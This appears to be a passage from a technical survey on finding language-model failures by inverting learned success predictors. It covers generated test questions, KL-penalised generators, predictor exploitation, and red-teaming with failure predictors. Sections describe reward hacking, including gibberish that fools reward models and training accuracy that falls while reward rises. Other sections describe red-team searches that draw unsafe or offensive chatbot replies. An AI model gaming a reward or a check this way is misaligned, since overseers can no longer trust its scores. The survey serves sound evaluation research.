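Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, measured how often language models write faulty questions. They asked models to write tests in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's thoughts, with a fixed share of questions at each of five difficulty levels. A panel of ten or more models then answered the questions. The researchers removed questions that broke the rules, were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key, which left 14,893 of 16,669. The share removed ranged from 3.5% to 14.1%, depending on which model wrote the questions.

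Models that wrote more faulty questions tended to write tests that separated strong models from weak ones less well, with a correlation of about −0.62. Zheng and colleagues conclude that many tests look hard because their questions are invalid or ambiguous. With only six question-writers, the correlation is weak evidence on its own, but the explanation is plausible because a strong model has little advantage on a question with no right answer. Skill at answering questions was also only a moderate guide to skill at writing them, with a correlation of about 0.37, so the most capable model won't necessarily write the best tests.

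### Editing a question step by step

The tester can also start from a question with a known answer and make several altered versions of it. The assessor scores each version, and the tester keeps the one with the lowest prediction and alters it again, stopping when the prediction falls below the threshold or no edit lowers it further.

Suppose the starting question is "A shop sells 12 pens at £3 each. How much money does it take?" The answer is £36, and an assessor predicts success with a probability of 0.97. Writing the numbers as words lowers the prediction to 0.95. Adding a sentence about seven unsold pencils then lowers it to 0.90, and adding a 25% discount on every third pen lowers it to 0.60. Only the discount changes the answer, to £33, because four pens now cost £2.25 each. The tester therefore has to recalculate the answer before testing the model.

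The easiest way to keep the answer key correct is to restrict the search to edits that can't change the answer. Zhu and colleagues, for example, paraphrased problems and added context or answer choices. According to the supplement to the ADeLe study, which describes their work, such changes mostly raise the demands on understanding language and picking out relevant information. A search limited to them will therefore miss failures that appear only when, for example, the reasoning is harder.

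The assessor also has to respond to small changes in the question. One that uses only whole-level demand ratings gives the same prediction after most single edits, which doesn't show the search which edits to keep, so an assessor that reads the text itself works better. Even then, a search that accepts only immediate improvements will miss two edits that lower the prediction only when combined. Keeping several versions of the question at each step makes this less likely. Over a long search, the question can also drift away from anything a user would ask. If the goal is to explain a failure, the size of the edit has to be limited as well.

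*CoDiQ* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) built a large system of this kind for mathematics and programming questions. The system starts with an easy question and prompts a language model up to eight times to make it harder, with suggestions such as adding constraints or disguising a known theorem. After each rewrite, the system estimates the question's difficulty, and a second language model checks whether it has a solution. The process stops at the first rewrite that is easier than the previous version or appears unsolvable.

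One of the two difficulty estimates comes from a small network trained to predict whether an answer will be correct. It uses the activations of Qwen3-8B during up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning. The network is similar to an assessor, except that it predicts success after the model has begun working on the question. The other estimate comes from a language model that ranks questions by difficulty. Peng and colleagues report that their questions are harder than those from mathematics and programming contests, but they base this comparison on the two estimates, not on any model's error rate.

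For most of the models that wrote the questions, the share of solvable questions fell as difficulty rose. Peng and colleagues call the unsolvable ones "fake hard". Three experts examined a sample of 200 questions and judged 82% of those the system had accepted to be sound. The remaining 18% matter a great deal in a search for failures. Suppose a target model answers 100 accepted questions, fails on 20% of the 82 sound ones and is marked wrong on all 18 flawed ones. It then has about 34 apparent failures, more than half of them caused by flawed questions.

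The checker also rejects sound questions. These made up about 10% of its rejections, and the experts found that the checking model had judged them unsolvable because they were too hard for it. Such questions are especially useful for finding the failures of a very capable target model, but an automatic checker weaker than the target is likely to reject them.

### Sampling questions in proportion to predicted failure

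A generator can aim at predicted failures from the beginning. Let p(x) be the probability that a generator, such as a language model told to write realistic user questions, produces question x. We want the distribution of questions on which the target model fails, p(x | V = 0). Bayes' rule gives

p(x | V = 0) = p(x) P(V = 0 | x) / P(V = 0).

The assessor estimates P(V = 1 | x) as a(x), so its estimate of P(V = 0 | x) is 1 − a(x). The denominator is the same for every question, which leaves

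p(x | V = 0) ∝ p(x)(1 − a(x)).

A question therefore appears more often if it is common or if the assessor predicts that the target model will fail on it. The simplest way to sample from this distribution is to generate a question and keep it with probability 1 − a(x). To draw only from the predicted-failure set, the tester instead keeps every question with a(x) < t and discards the rest. Neither method requires training, and the questions stay as realistic as the generator's ordinary output. But if the average predicted failure rate is 1%, the first method discards about 99 questions for every one it keeps.

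Training the generator avoids that waste. In reinforcement learning, a model tries outputs and adjusts itself to get more of some reward. But if the generator's only reward is for low predicted success, its best strategy is to produce the single highest-reward text every time, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The tester would then get the same failure over and over, even if the assessor were perfect.

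The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the original generator. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new distribution q is from the old one:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x) / p(x)).

Let the reward be log(1 − a(x)), the logarithm of the predicted chance of failure, and give the penalty a weight of 1. Training then maximises

J(q) = Σ q(x) log(1 − a(x)) − Σ q(x) log(q(x) / p(x)).

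Combining the two sums gives

J(q) = −Σ q(x) log( q(x) / [p(x)(1 − a(x))] ).

Now let Z be the sum of p(x)(1 − a(x)) over all questions, and let p*(x) = p(x)(1 − a(x)) / Z, which is the distribution that Bayes' rule gave. Substituting it in gives

J(q) = log Z − KL(q ‖ p*).

Z doesn't depend on q, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. So J is highest when q = p*, and the trained generator ideally produces questions in the proportions given by Bayes' rule. Korbak and colleagues derive this for a reward equal to the log probability that a text is inoffensive, and the same argument holds if "inoffensive" is replaced with "a predicted failure".

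*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for any penalty weight β. The generator's ideal distribution is then proportional to p(x)(1 − a(x))^(1/β). Suppose a generator can write only three questions. The last three columns of this table give each question's probability after training.

| Question | p(x) | a(x) | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
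| Occasional | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Rare | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.59 |

At β = 1, the common question still makes up 27% of the output, although the target model will probably answer it correctly, because it is asked so often that it accounts for 27% of all expected failures. A lower β concentrates the output on the question with the lowest predicted chance of success, and a higher β keeps the output closer to what users ask. β = 1 therefore suits a tester who wants to know which failures users will meet, while a lower β suits one who mainly wants a high yield of failures.

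Real training only approximates this result. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing the wrong target distribution from failing to reach the right one, and a generator can have both problems. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that, in practice, an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the generator has moved a certain distance. The derivation also takes a(x) as given, so training will reproduce the assessor's mistakes.

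CoDiQ also includes a trained generator, with a cruder reward. The reward is 0 for an invalid question, between 0.3 and 0.6 for a valid question that is no harder than the last, and between 0.74 and 1 for a valid question that is harder. It therefore depends much more on whether the question became harder than on how much harder it became. After training on 1,173 examples, the generator averaged 3.4 rounds of rewriting, compared with 2.4 for the untrained model with the same prompt.

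### Learning the inverse

A generator can also take the desired score as an input. Kumar and Levine (2019), in *Model Inversion Networks for Model-Based Optimization*, used records of inputs and their scores to train networks that map a score y to an input x. Many inputs can share a score, so the network also takes a list of random numbers z. Changing z while keeping y fixed gives different inputs with the same intended score.

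Kumar and Levine wanted to avoid searching directly for inputs that a predictor scores highly, because such a search tends to find the predictor's mistakes. A network that has learned to produce realistic inputs is less prone to this problem. As a check, they separately trained an ordinary predictor and accepted an input only if its predicted score was close to the requested one. When they asked for handwritten digits with the thickest possible strokes, the full method produced thick but readable digits, while direct search turned on stray pixels and often left no digit at all.

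Their experiments used images, protein designs and simulated decision problems, not text. The results also show that asking for scores outside the range of the training data can fail. One network learned from photographs of people over 15 and had to generate the youngest faces it could. Human raters put these at 13.6 years on average, younger than anyone in the data. A second network learned from people over 25, but its faces averaged 26.2, still within the training range. A tester whose records contain few near-certain failures might likewise ask for a success probability of 0.01 and get questions no harder than those already on file.

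Tomikawa and Uto (2025), in *Difficulty-Controllable Multiple-Choice Question Generation Using Large Language Models and Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a learned inverse for text. Their generator, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, reads a passage and a difficulty number between −3 and 3, and writes a question with four options. To get difficulty numbers for training, they had 77 question-answering systems of varying quality answer almost 88,000 existing questions. They then fitted the Rasch model, a standard formula from exam research in which a system of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

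P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

To get a success probability of P, a tester inverts this formula and asks the generator for inputs of difficulty b = θ − ln(P / (1 − P)). For the median system, with θ = −0.08, a 10% chance of success requires a difficulty of about 2.1.

Tomikawa and Uto first trained the generator to imitate the existing questions. They then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. In each pair, the better output was the question with the requested difficulty, and the worse one was another question about the same passage. To test the generator, they had the 77 systems answer its questions. The average gap between requested and measured difficulty was 1.41 after the first stage and 1.07 after the second. That error is still large, because if a tester requests a 10% chance of success and the difficulty is off by 1.07, the true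 chance is about 4% or 24%.

Prompting alone did not control difficulty. Tomikawa and Uto gave GPT-4.1 mini up to 30 sets of examples and asked for questions at difficulties −2, 0 and 2. The average measured difficulties were all between −1.2 and −1.7 and had no relation to the difficulty requested. The trained generator's averages for the same three targets were −1.89, 0.32 and 2.18.

Some of the trained generator's hard questions may be hard only because they are faulty. An automatic judge found exactly one correct option in 91% of the human-written questions but only 76% of the generated ones. Questions with no correct option can raise the measured difficulty because the 77 systems will often be marked wrong on them. Faulty questions don't explain the whole effect, though, since Tomikawa and Uto found that the questions with a single correct answer required more reasoning across several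 sentences as the requested difficulty rose. Their difficulty numbers also describe 77 fairly small systems as a group, so a tester looking for the failures of one language model would need numbers based on that model's own answers.

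## Inputs that fool the predictor instead of the model

The main objection to inverting a success predictor is that the language model often correctly answers the questions the predictor gives the lowest chance of success.

Every assessor makes mistakes, so it predicts failure on some questions that the target model answers easily. Inversion picks out the questions with the most extreme predictions, some because the target model really fails on them and others because the assessor is wrong. Mistakes are likely to be more common among these questions than among questions in general. A tester may therefore end up with a list of the assessor's errors and learn little about the target model. Predictor exploitation means finding such errors instead of inputs on which the target model behaves as predicted.

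The problem tends to be worse when the target model fails less often. Suppose the target model fails on 5,000 of 100,000 questions, and the assessor predicts failure for 80% of those and for 2% of the rest. The predicted-failure set then holds 4,000 real failures and 1,900 mistakes, so 68% of the set are real failures. If a better target model fails on only 100 of the questions and the assessor's error rates stay the same, the set holds 80 real failures and 1,998 mistakes, so less than 4% are real failures.

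### Why extreme scores overstate the truth

Even purely random errors make extreme predictions too extreme. Let the assessor's score be the log-odds of failure, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of failure. Suppose that

score = truth + error,

where truth and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance. Nothing then distinguishes the two parts statistically, so for any given score their expected values must be equal. Since they add up to the score, each is expected to be half of it. A question with a score of 4 appears to have a 98% chance of causing a failure, but its expected true score is 2, which corresponds to 88%.

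If the variances differ, the expected truth for a score s is

s × Var(truth) / (Var(truth) + Var(error)).

Suppose the true log-odds of success and the predictor's error are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The expected true log-odds are then the predicted log-odds multiplied by the truth's share of the total variance. If the error has three times the variance of the truth, a predicted log-odds of 4 (98%) gives an expected true log-odds of 1 (73%). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives this formula for the related problem of optimizing against a reward model.

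This kind of error is fairly harmless because the model is still more likely to fail on questions with higher scores, so the search moves toward real failures. Calibration can remove the exaggeration, in this example by halving every score. The data-wrangling assessor described earlier was overconfident in this way, but nearly all of its predicted failures were real.

Without calibration, the exaggeration grows with the number of candidates. Ma and Zhao (2026) call this the "selection tax" in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, a preprint on using learned models to choose designs. They prove that if a predictor's errors average zero and have spread σ, it overestimates the best-looking of N candidates by at most 2σ√(ln N) on average. That limit is 4.3σ for 100 candidates and 7.4σ for a million.

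Rare, large errors are more dangerous because ordinary tests miss them. Suppose an assessor is badly wrong about one question in 10,000. A random test of 1,000 questions has a 90% chance of including no such question. But a pool of 10,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and inversion will select that question if its score is the most extreme in the pool. Ma and Zhao prove that a predictor can be almost perfectly accurate on average and still select the worst possible candidate.

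### When the search leaves the training data

An assessor's errors tend to be larger on inputs unlike its training data, and they may all be in the same direction. Suppose an assessor has trained on prompts of 50 to 500 words, and the target model failed more often on the longer ones. The assessor may learn to predict failure from length alone. A search for the lowest predicted success could then produce a 20,000-word prompt that is mostly padding and ends by asking for the sum of two and two. The target model might answer it easily. Halving the scores wouldn't help, because a more extreme score no longer means failure is more likely.

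Commercial routers, which send each question to a cheap or an expensive language model, may make this kind of error. Many routers choose by predicting which models will answer correctly. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 questions. No router scored above 0.20 on a scale where 1 means that harder questions always go to stronger models and 0 means no relation between difficulty and model strength. Most routers sent nearly all the questions from one benchmark to the same model, however hard each question was. Wang and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring routers, which balances accuracy against cost, rewards this behaviour, so it may not come entirely from bad predictions. They work for a company and propose their own router.

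*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) tested a router on questions that a weak model answered as well as GPT-4o did. The router still sent all the mathematics, programming and translation questions to GPT-4o. An assessor that had learned to rate mathematics as hard would make a similar mistake, and inverting it could produce simple sums that the target model gets right.

### Overoptimised reward models

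The best measurements of how search exploits a learned score come from reward models. A reward model predicts how much people will like a response, and developers train chatbots to produce responses that it scores highly. Although a reward model scores outputs and an assessor scores inputs, in both cases a search looks for extreme values of an imperfect score.

Gao and colleagues needed a true score to compare with the predicted one, but human judgements were too expensive, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used its preferences to train other reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then searched for responses that the trained models scored highly. In one method, a language model wrote n responses to a prompt, and they kept the one with the highest predicted score. As they searched harder, the predicted score kept rising, while the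 true score rose at first and then fell.

For this method, the true score closely followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected responses and the language model's ordinary ones. That divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score peaks at 1.0 when n is about 147. At n = 60,000, the largest number Gao and colleagues tried, it is down to 0.66. A tester who judged the search by its predicted scores would have no sign that anything had gone wrong.

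If the errors had been purely random, the true score would have kept rising with the predicted one. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to responses unlike the training data. The fall was smaller for larger reward models and for those trained on more data.

A later survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports much the same pattern across model sizes and training methods, including methods that don't train a separate reward model. More data seems to help only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) increased the number of training comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that reward gains followed the square root of the logarithm of that number, a quantity that rises by only 40% over this range. In an extreme case, *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that optimising against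 a leading reward model produced gibberish that the model scored above GPT-5's answers at least 97.6% of the time, while random strings never beat those answers.

### Designs chosen by a learned score

Offline model-based optimisation is even closer to inverting an assessor. Engineers use it to look for better designs, such as proteins or robot bodies, when they have records of past designs but can't easily test new ones. They train a model to predict a design's quality, then search for the design with the highest predicted quality. A tester runs the same search on an assessor, with questions in place of designs and the chance of failure in place of quality. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) still describes the main difficulty as the search drifting into regions where the model's predictions are unreliable.

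*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared methods on seven tasks. Each method proposed 128 designs, and the results below give the true score of the best one, averaged over eight trials. Plain search adjusts designs to raise the score predicted by a single model. The methods in the last two columns use several models and try to raise either their average or their lowest prediction.

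| Task | Best design in the data | Plain search | Average of several models | Lowest of several models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot's body | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.445 | 0.479 |
| D'Kitty robot's body | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.892 | 0.889 |
| Superconducting material | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.499 | 0.506 |
| Controller for a hopping robot | 1.000 | 1.035 | 1.586 | 1.391 |

On the ant task, the best of the 128 designs from plain search was about half as good as one already in the data. But plain search improved on the data in five of the seven tasks, so exploitation doesn't always ruin a search. A tester can't tell in advance which kind of task an assessor will resemble.

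### Running the target model on every candidate

The most reliable remedy is to run the target model on each candidate and check its answer. Ma and Zhao prove more generally that conclusions remain sound however a learned model proposes candidates, as long as the conclusions come only from true tests. A bad assessor can then waste the tester's time, but it can't cause a false failure to be confirmed.

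But the check itself must be accurate. Ma and Zhao cite an automated laboratory that used a learned model's rankings and reported dozens of new compounds. Independent researchers later concluded that most of them were misidentified or already known. Similarly, an incorrect answer key can put correct answers on a list of language model failures.

The check must also use the current target model. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied robot agents (programs that control simulated vehicles and bodies) using records from the agents' training. When they reran 4,547 parking situations with the finished agent, 71 recorded failures had become successes and 20 recorded successes had become failures, so the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. They also counted only new failures, because a search that starts from known failures can return those same failures.

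Running the target model on a question shows whether it fails there, but testing only the predicted failures can't reveal the ones the assessor missed. In the first example above, the target model fails on 5,000 questions, and the predicted-failure set contains 4,000 of them. A tester who runs the model on the whole set will rule out all 1,900 questions wrongly predicted as failures but still miss 1,000 real ones. The assessor predicted success on those 1,000 questions, and they may be the failures that most surprise users.

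Finding the failures that the assessor misses requires testing questions it didn't choose. If the tester runs the target model on 1,000 random questions from the other 94,100, the model will fail on about 11. That is a poor yield, but it gives some examples to study and an estimate of how many failures the assessor misses.

The tester can also measure how often inversion goes wrong. Ma and Zhao recommend repeatedly drawing a new pool, taking the candidate with the best predicted score, and testing only that one. This imitates the search, whereas a random test mostly measures the assessor on questions that the search would never pick. In experiments with 432 learned models, a measure from these tests had a rank correlation of at least 0.80 with search performance, while the correlation for R², a standard measure of accuracy, was as low as 0.33. The tasks involved choosing settings and architectures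 for neural networks, so the figures may differ for language model failures.

### Staying close to known data

Another remedy is to keep the search where the assessor has training data. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) searched for situations where robot agents would fail, but required every situation to obey the rules used in training. For example, a parking task could not have another car already in the target space. This also excludes tasks that no agent could complete. The equivalent for a language model is to reject questions that have no answer.

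The KL penalty described earlier also keeps a generator near its starting point, much as stopping training early would. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty didn't improve the true score at any given distance from that point, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. A tester could get a similar benefit by checking samples during the search and stopping when the share of confirmed failures begins to fall.

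Any such limit also restricts what the search can find. If the assessor's training data contain no questions about calendars, a search that stays close to those data will probably miss a failure on leap years.

### Using several assessors

A tester can train several assessors and average their predictions, or accept a candidate only if all of them predict failure. Averaging cancels the errors that are peculiar to one assessor but leaves those that all of them share. If the shared error has variance c and the separate errors have variance e, the average of k assessors has error variance

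c + e/k.

Suppose the truth has variance 1 and both c and e are 0.5. With one assessor, a score of 4 has an expected truth of 2, as before. With ten, it rises to 2.58, and no number of assessors can raise it above 2.67.

Disagreement between assessors is a useful warning, but it can't reveal an error they all share (*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, 2026). Assessors trained on the same records will often share errors. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that groups of reward models reduced exploitation but didn't end it, because their members had similar error patterns. Groups whose members were pretrained separately did better than groups whose members differed only in the final stage of training.

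*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems, using the combined judgement of several models as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. In the ant task, using several models produced better designs than plain search, but they were still worse than the best design already recorded.

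### Making the scores pessimistic

Trabucco and colleagues trained a model to give low scores to designs it had little reason to rate highly. During training, they ran the search for 50 steps from known designs to find the inputs that a search would favour. They then minimised

½ × average of (f(x) − y)² + α × (average f on the search's designs − average f on known designs),

where f(x) is the predicted quality of design x and y is its true quality. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second lowers the scores of designs that the search finds, unless the data support them. On a normalised average over the seven tasks, this method scored 0.985, compared with 0.750 for plain search and 0.852 for the average of several models. It was also the only method to beat the best design in the data on every task.

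For a tester, f would be the predicted chance of failure, so being pessimistic about the search means assuming that the target model will succeed on unfamiliar questions. Someone deciding whether to trust the model should assume it will fail on them, so the two shouldn't use the same adjusted assessor. The adjusted scores also can't be read as probabilities, so a threshold of 0.1 no longer corresponds to a 10% chance.

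If α is too low, the search still exploits the model's errors, and if it is too high, the search never leaves the known data. Trabucco and colleagues found a way to set α that worked across their tasks, but nobody knows whether it would work for text. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) still compares against both this method and Kumar and Levine's inversion networks. *ROOT* (2025) argues that the amount of past data limits all such methods.

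### Retraining on refuted predictions

When the target model succeeds on an input where the assessor predicted failure, the tester gains a labelled example of the assessor's mistake. Adding these examples to the assessor's training data should make the same mistake less likely. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) did this with reward models in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. They trained a language model to find poor responses that received high scores, added those responses to the reward model's training data, and found that the reward model became harder to exploit.

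In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured the effect of repeatedly retraining a reward model. In each of four rounds, they collected new responses from a small chatbot, labelled them with a larger reward model that stood in for people, and retrained the smaller reward model that guided the chatbot. After the first round, an intense search drove the true score below zero. After four rounds, the true score stayed positive if they had restarted the chatbot's training in each round. Keeping the data from every round worked best. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little exploitation remained after the fourth.

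Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns of this kind. By their formula, splitting a fixed-length search into k rounds, with retraining between them, improves the true score in proportion to ln k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. The formula also implies that retraining does not reduce the purely random part of the error.

An assessor is easier to retrain than a reward model when a program can mark the target model's answers, because no one has to collect human opinions. But if the tester adds only refuted failure predictions to the training data, retraining corrects only false alarms, and the assessor may learn to predict success more often and miss even more failures. The tester should therefore also add results from randomly chosen questions, including failures that the assessor didn't predict. Each retrained assessor needs a new audit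 because retraining can introduce new errors.

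## Red-teaming with a failure predictor

Even an assessor that makes many mistakes can save a red-teamer most of the work. Suppose a red-teamer has 100,000 prompts, and the target model would fail on 5% of them. The assessor flags a prompt when it predicts failure. It flags 60% of the prompts on which the model would fail and 5% of those on which it would succeed.

| | Model fails | Model succeeds | Total | Share that fail |
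|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,000 | 4,750 | 7,750 | 39% |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 90,250 | 92,250 | 2.2% |
| All prompts | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 | 5% |

Random testing takes 20 runs of the target model on average to find a failure. Testing only the flagged prompts takes about 2.6, even though most flags are false alarms. But the predictor misses 2,000 failures, and finding one of those takes about 46 runs on unflagged prompts.

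In general, if the model fails on a share π of prompts, and the assessor flags a share r of the failures and a share s of the successes, the share of flagged prompts that fail is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)s).

Dividing this by π gives the lift, which is how many times more often the model fails on flagged prompts than on random ones, here 7.7. The lift rises towards r/s, or 12, as failures become rarer, but each failure still takes more runs to find. If the model failed on only 0.5% of prompts, finding a confirmed failure would take about 18 runs with the assessor and 200 without it.

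Real predictors can be much weaker. In a 2020 Stanford student project, *Adversarial Weakness Recognition for Efficient Black-Box Validation*, Moss trained a failure predictor for a network that reads handwritten digits. The network misread 677 of 10,000 images. The predictor flagged 627 images, including 153 that the network had misread. Its false alarm rate was about 5%, as in the invented example, but it found only 23% of the failures. A confirmed failure therefore took 4.1 runs on average, instead of 14.8 without the predictor. The 10,000 images included some of the predictor's training data, so the predictor might do worse on new images.

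### Simulated agents that rarely fail

The gains are largest for systems that almost never fail. In 2018, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* tested a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated human body, which failed if it fell over. The assessor's main input was the starting conditions, either the shape of the track or the position of the body's joints.

After training on about 300,000 attempts, a typical humanoid agent fell once in about 110,000 attempts. Collecting enough falls from the finished agent to train an assessor would have taken more attempts than training the agent. The researchers instead used records from earlier in training, when the agent fell more often. They gave the assessor the stage of training as an extra input, so it could learn from the weaker versions and make predictions for the finished one.

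To see why this can work, suppose the chance of failure is g(x)h(θ), where g(x) depends on the starting position and h(θ) on the version of the agent. If an early version fails 1,000 times more often than the finished agent, the same number of attempts gives about 1,000 times as many failures from which to learn g. A search needs only g to rank starting positions, because h is the same for all of them. The method doesn't work if the finished agent fails in ways that the earlier versions didn't.

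To search for a failure, the researchers drew a set of random starting conditions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this with a new set until the agent failed. The median number of attempts needed to find a failure fell from 1,000 to 5 for the car and from 110,000 to 33 for the humanoid. A simpler search reran the starting positions that had led to falls during training. It took about 10,000 attempts for the humanoid and found no failures for one of the five agents.

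A tester could similarly train an assessor on an earlier or smaller version of a language model. But text varies in many more ways than a track or a set of joint positions, so these gains are a poor guide to what the tester would achieve.

### Vision systems and robots

*AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) used Gaussian processes to predict failures of image-recognition systems. A Gaussian process predicts the result for an untested input from the results for similar inputs. It also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and the uncertainty is larger for inputs unlike any already tested.

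The main test targeted a system that spots other aircraft in camera images. A language model described scenes by choosing a time of day, cloud cover, background, season and weather from fixed lists, with 1,440 possible combinations. GPT-4o drew the scenes, and the Gaussian processes learned from the results. On a fixed share of steps, the search ignored the language model's choice and used the scene with the highest predicted chance of failure. This method found failures faster than replacing the choice with a random scene, and found many more than leaving every choice to the language model. Letting the language model consult the Gaussian processes itself worked less well, partly because it sometimes repeated a scene.

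Martin and colleagues also tested networks that identify coloured digits. They removed every 7, every cyan digit or ten random combinations of digit and colour from the training images. The search did best when the missing images shared a digit or colour. With only 100 combinations, though, a tester could try them all.

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma et al., 2025) studied two programs that controlled a real robot arm, for which each test takes time and equipment. The programs picked up objects, and each succeeded about 65% of the time under normal conditions. An image-editing model altered photographs from the robot's cameras to show twelve new conditions, such as red lighting, a person near the table or a table at a different height.

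The researchers then measured how far each edited photograph was from the training photographs in the control program's internal representation. They counted a photograph as a predicted failure if this distance was above a threshold. They set the threshold so that about 35% of normal photographs exceeded it, to match the known failure rate. This method needs no examples of failure, but it assumes that unfamiliar images lead to failure. It also predicts a success rate for each condition, not the result of a single attempt.

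In more than 500 trials, the predicted and actual success rates differed by an average of 0.10 for one program and 0.19 for the other. Majumdar and colleagues consider both errors roughly in the range of noise. But with 20 trials per condition, chance alone would produce an average difference of at most about 0.09, which could explain most of the first error but not the second. The predictions were still accurate enough to rank the conditions. They correctly indicated that changing the table's height would reduce success far more than having a person stand nearby. The actual rate fell to about 10% with the new height and barely changed with the person.

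The researchers then trained one program on about 100 extra demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predicted performance. Success rates rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions and two- to fivefold under other lighting and backgrounds, for which the researchers had collected no new data.

### How far studies of language models have gone

No published study appears to have trained an assessor on a language model's right and wrong answers, inverted the assessor to produce new questions, and then checked the model's answers to them. Two studies have done substantial parts of this procedure, but both looked for unsafe or offensive replies instead of wrong answers.

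*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, September 2026) used a predictor to rank existing prompts. The study covered two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, and 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark. It addresses the problem that a few runs can easily miss an occasional failure. If a model gives an unsafe reply to a prompt 2% of the time, it has a 90% chance of passing all of five runs but only a 5% chance of passing all of 150.

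Broadwater and Broadwater ran each prompt five times and trained a classifier to predict unsafe replies from the prompt's text. They then used its scores to rank the prompts that had passed all five runs. The classifier that scored each prompt was trained only on prompts with different intents. A separate set of 150 runs per prompt showed which ones had hidden failures.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
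|---|---|---|
| Prompts that passed five runs | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Share with hidden failures | 16.0% | 3.8% |
| Share with hidden failures in the top tenth of the ranking | 40.8% | 7.1% |
| Lift | 2.54 | 1.87 |
| Share of all hidden failures in the top tenth | 25.4% | 18.7% |

A perfect ranking would have given a lift of about 6.2 for Qwen and 10 for Gemma, so the classifier was useful but far from perfect. Much of its success came from picking prompts similar to known failures. Ranking prompts by that similarity alone, with no trained classifier, gave lifts of 2.40 for Qwen and 1.68 for Gemma.

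Some of the hidden failures may also be marking errors. GPT-4o-mini marked the replies, and when a person checked a sample of 200, about 19% of the replies it had marked as failures looked acceptable. These errors accumulate over many runs because one reply marked unsafe makes the prompt count as a failure. If GPT-4o-mini wrongly marked one acceptable reply in 1,000 as unsafe, independently each time, a safe prompt would have a 14% chance of being counted as a failure over 150 runs.

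*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) came closer to full inversion because its search also edited the prompts. The researchers looked for prompts that drew offensive replies from older models, including the 3-billion-parameter chatbot BlenderBot. A Gaussian process predicted from each prompt's embedding how offensive the reply would be. After each batch of runs, the researchers updated it with the results and used it to choose the next batch. In one version, they used a second Gaussian process to choose which words to replace in the selected prompts.

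With a pool of a million machine-written prompts and a limit of 20,000 runs, the version that edited prompts found more than three times as many failures in BlenderBot as the methods without a predictor. This suggests that inverting a text-based predictor of a language model's failures can work, at least for finding offensive replies from a small chatbot. The predictor may have relied partly on an obvious cue, since offensive prompts tended to get offensive replies, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.46 across four pools of prompts. A classifier rather than a person labeled the replies as offensive or not.

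### Searches that don't use an assessor

A tester can also find many failures without predicting them. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write half a million questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot. A classifier then checked the chatbot's reply to every question and flagged 18,444 replies (3.7%) as offensive, so each failure took about 27 runs to find. The classifier can't reduce the number of runs per failure because it can judge a reply only after the chatbot has written it.

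Perez and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the question writer to draw more offensive replies from the chatbot. With the weakest penalty for moving away from the original writer, over 40% of its questions drew an offensive reply. That is fewer than 2.5 runs per failure, about the same as with the invented assessor, although training the question writer also required replies from the chatbot.

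*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the results of earlier runs to decide where to search next. The system starts with benchmark questions, and a language model (GPT-5.2 in the main tests) writes new ones, some similar to an earlier question and others on a new topic. It uses tools such as web search and Python to establish the correct answers, then runs the target model on the new questions.

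For each question v, the system counts the later questions that grew out of it, N(v), and how many of those the target model failed, E(v). When it chooses among questions that came from the same parent question u, it takes the one with the highest value of

E(v)/N(v) + β√(ln N(u) / N(v)).

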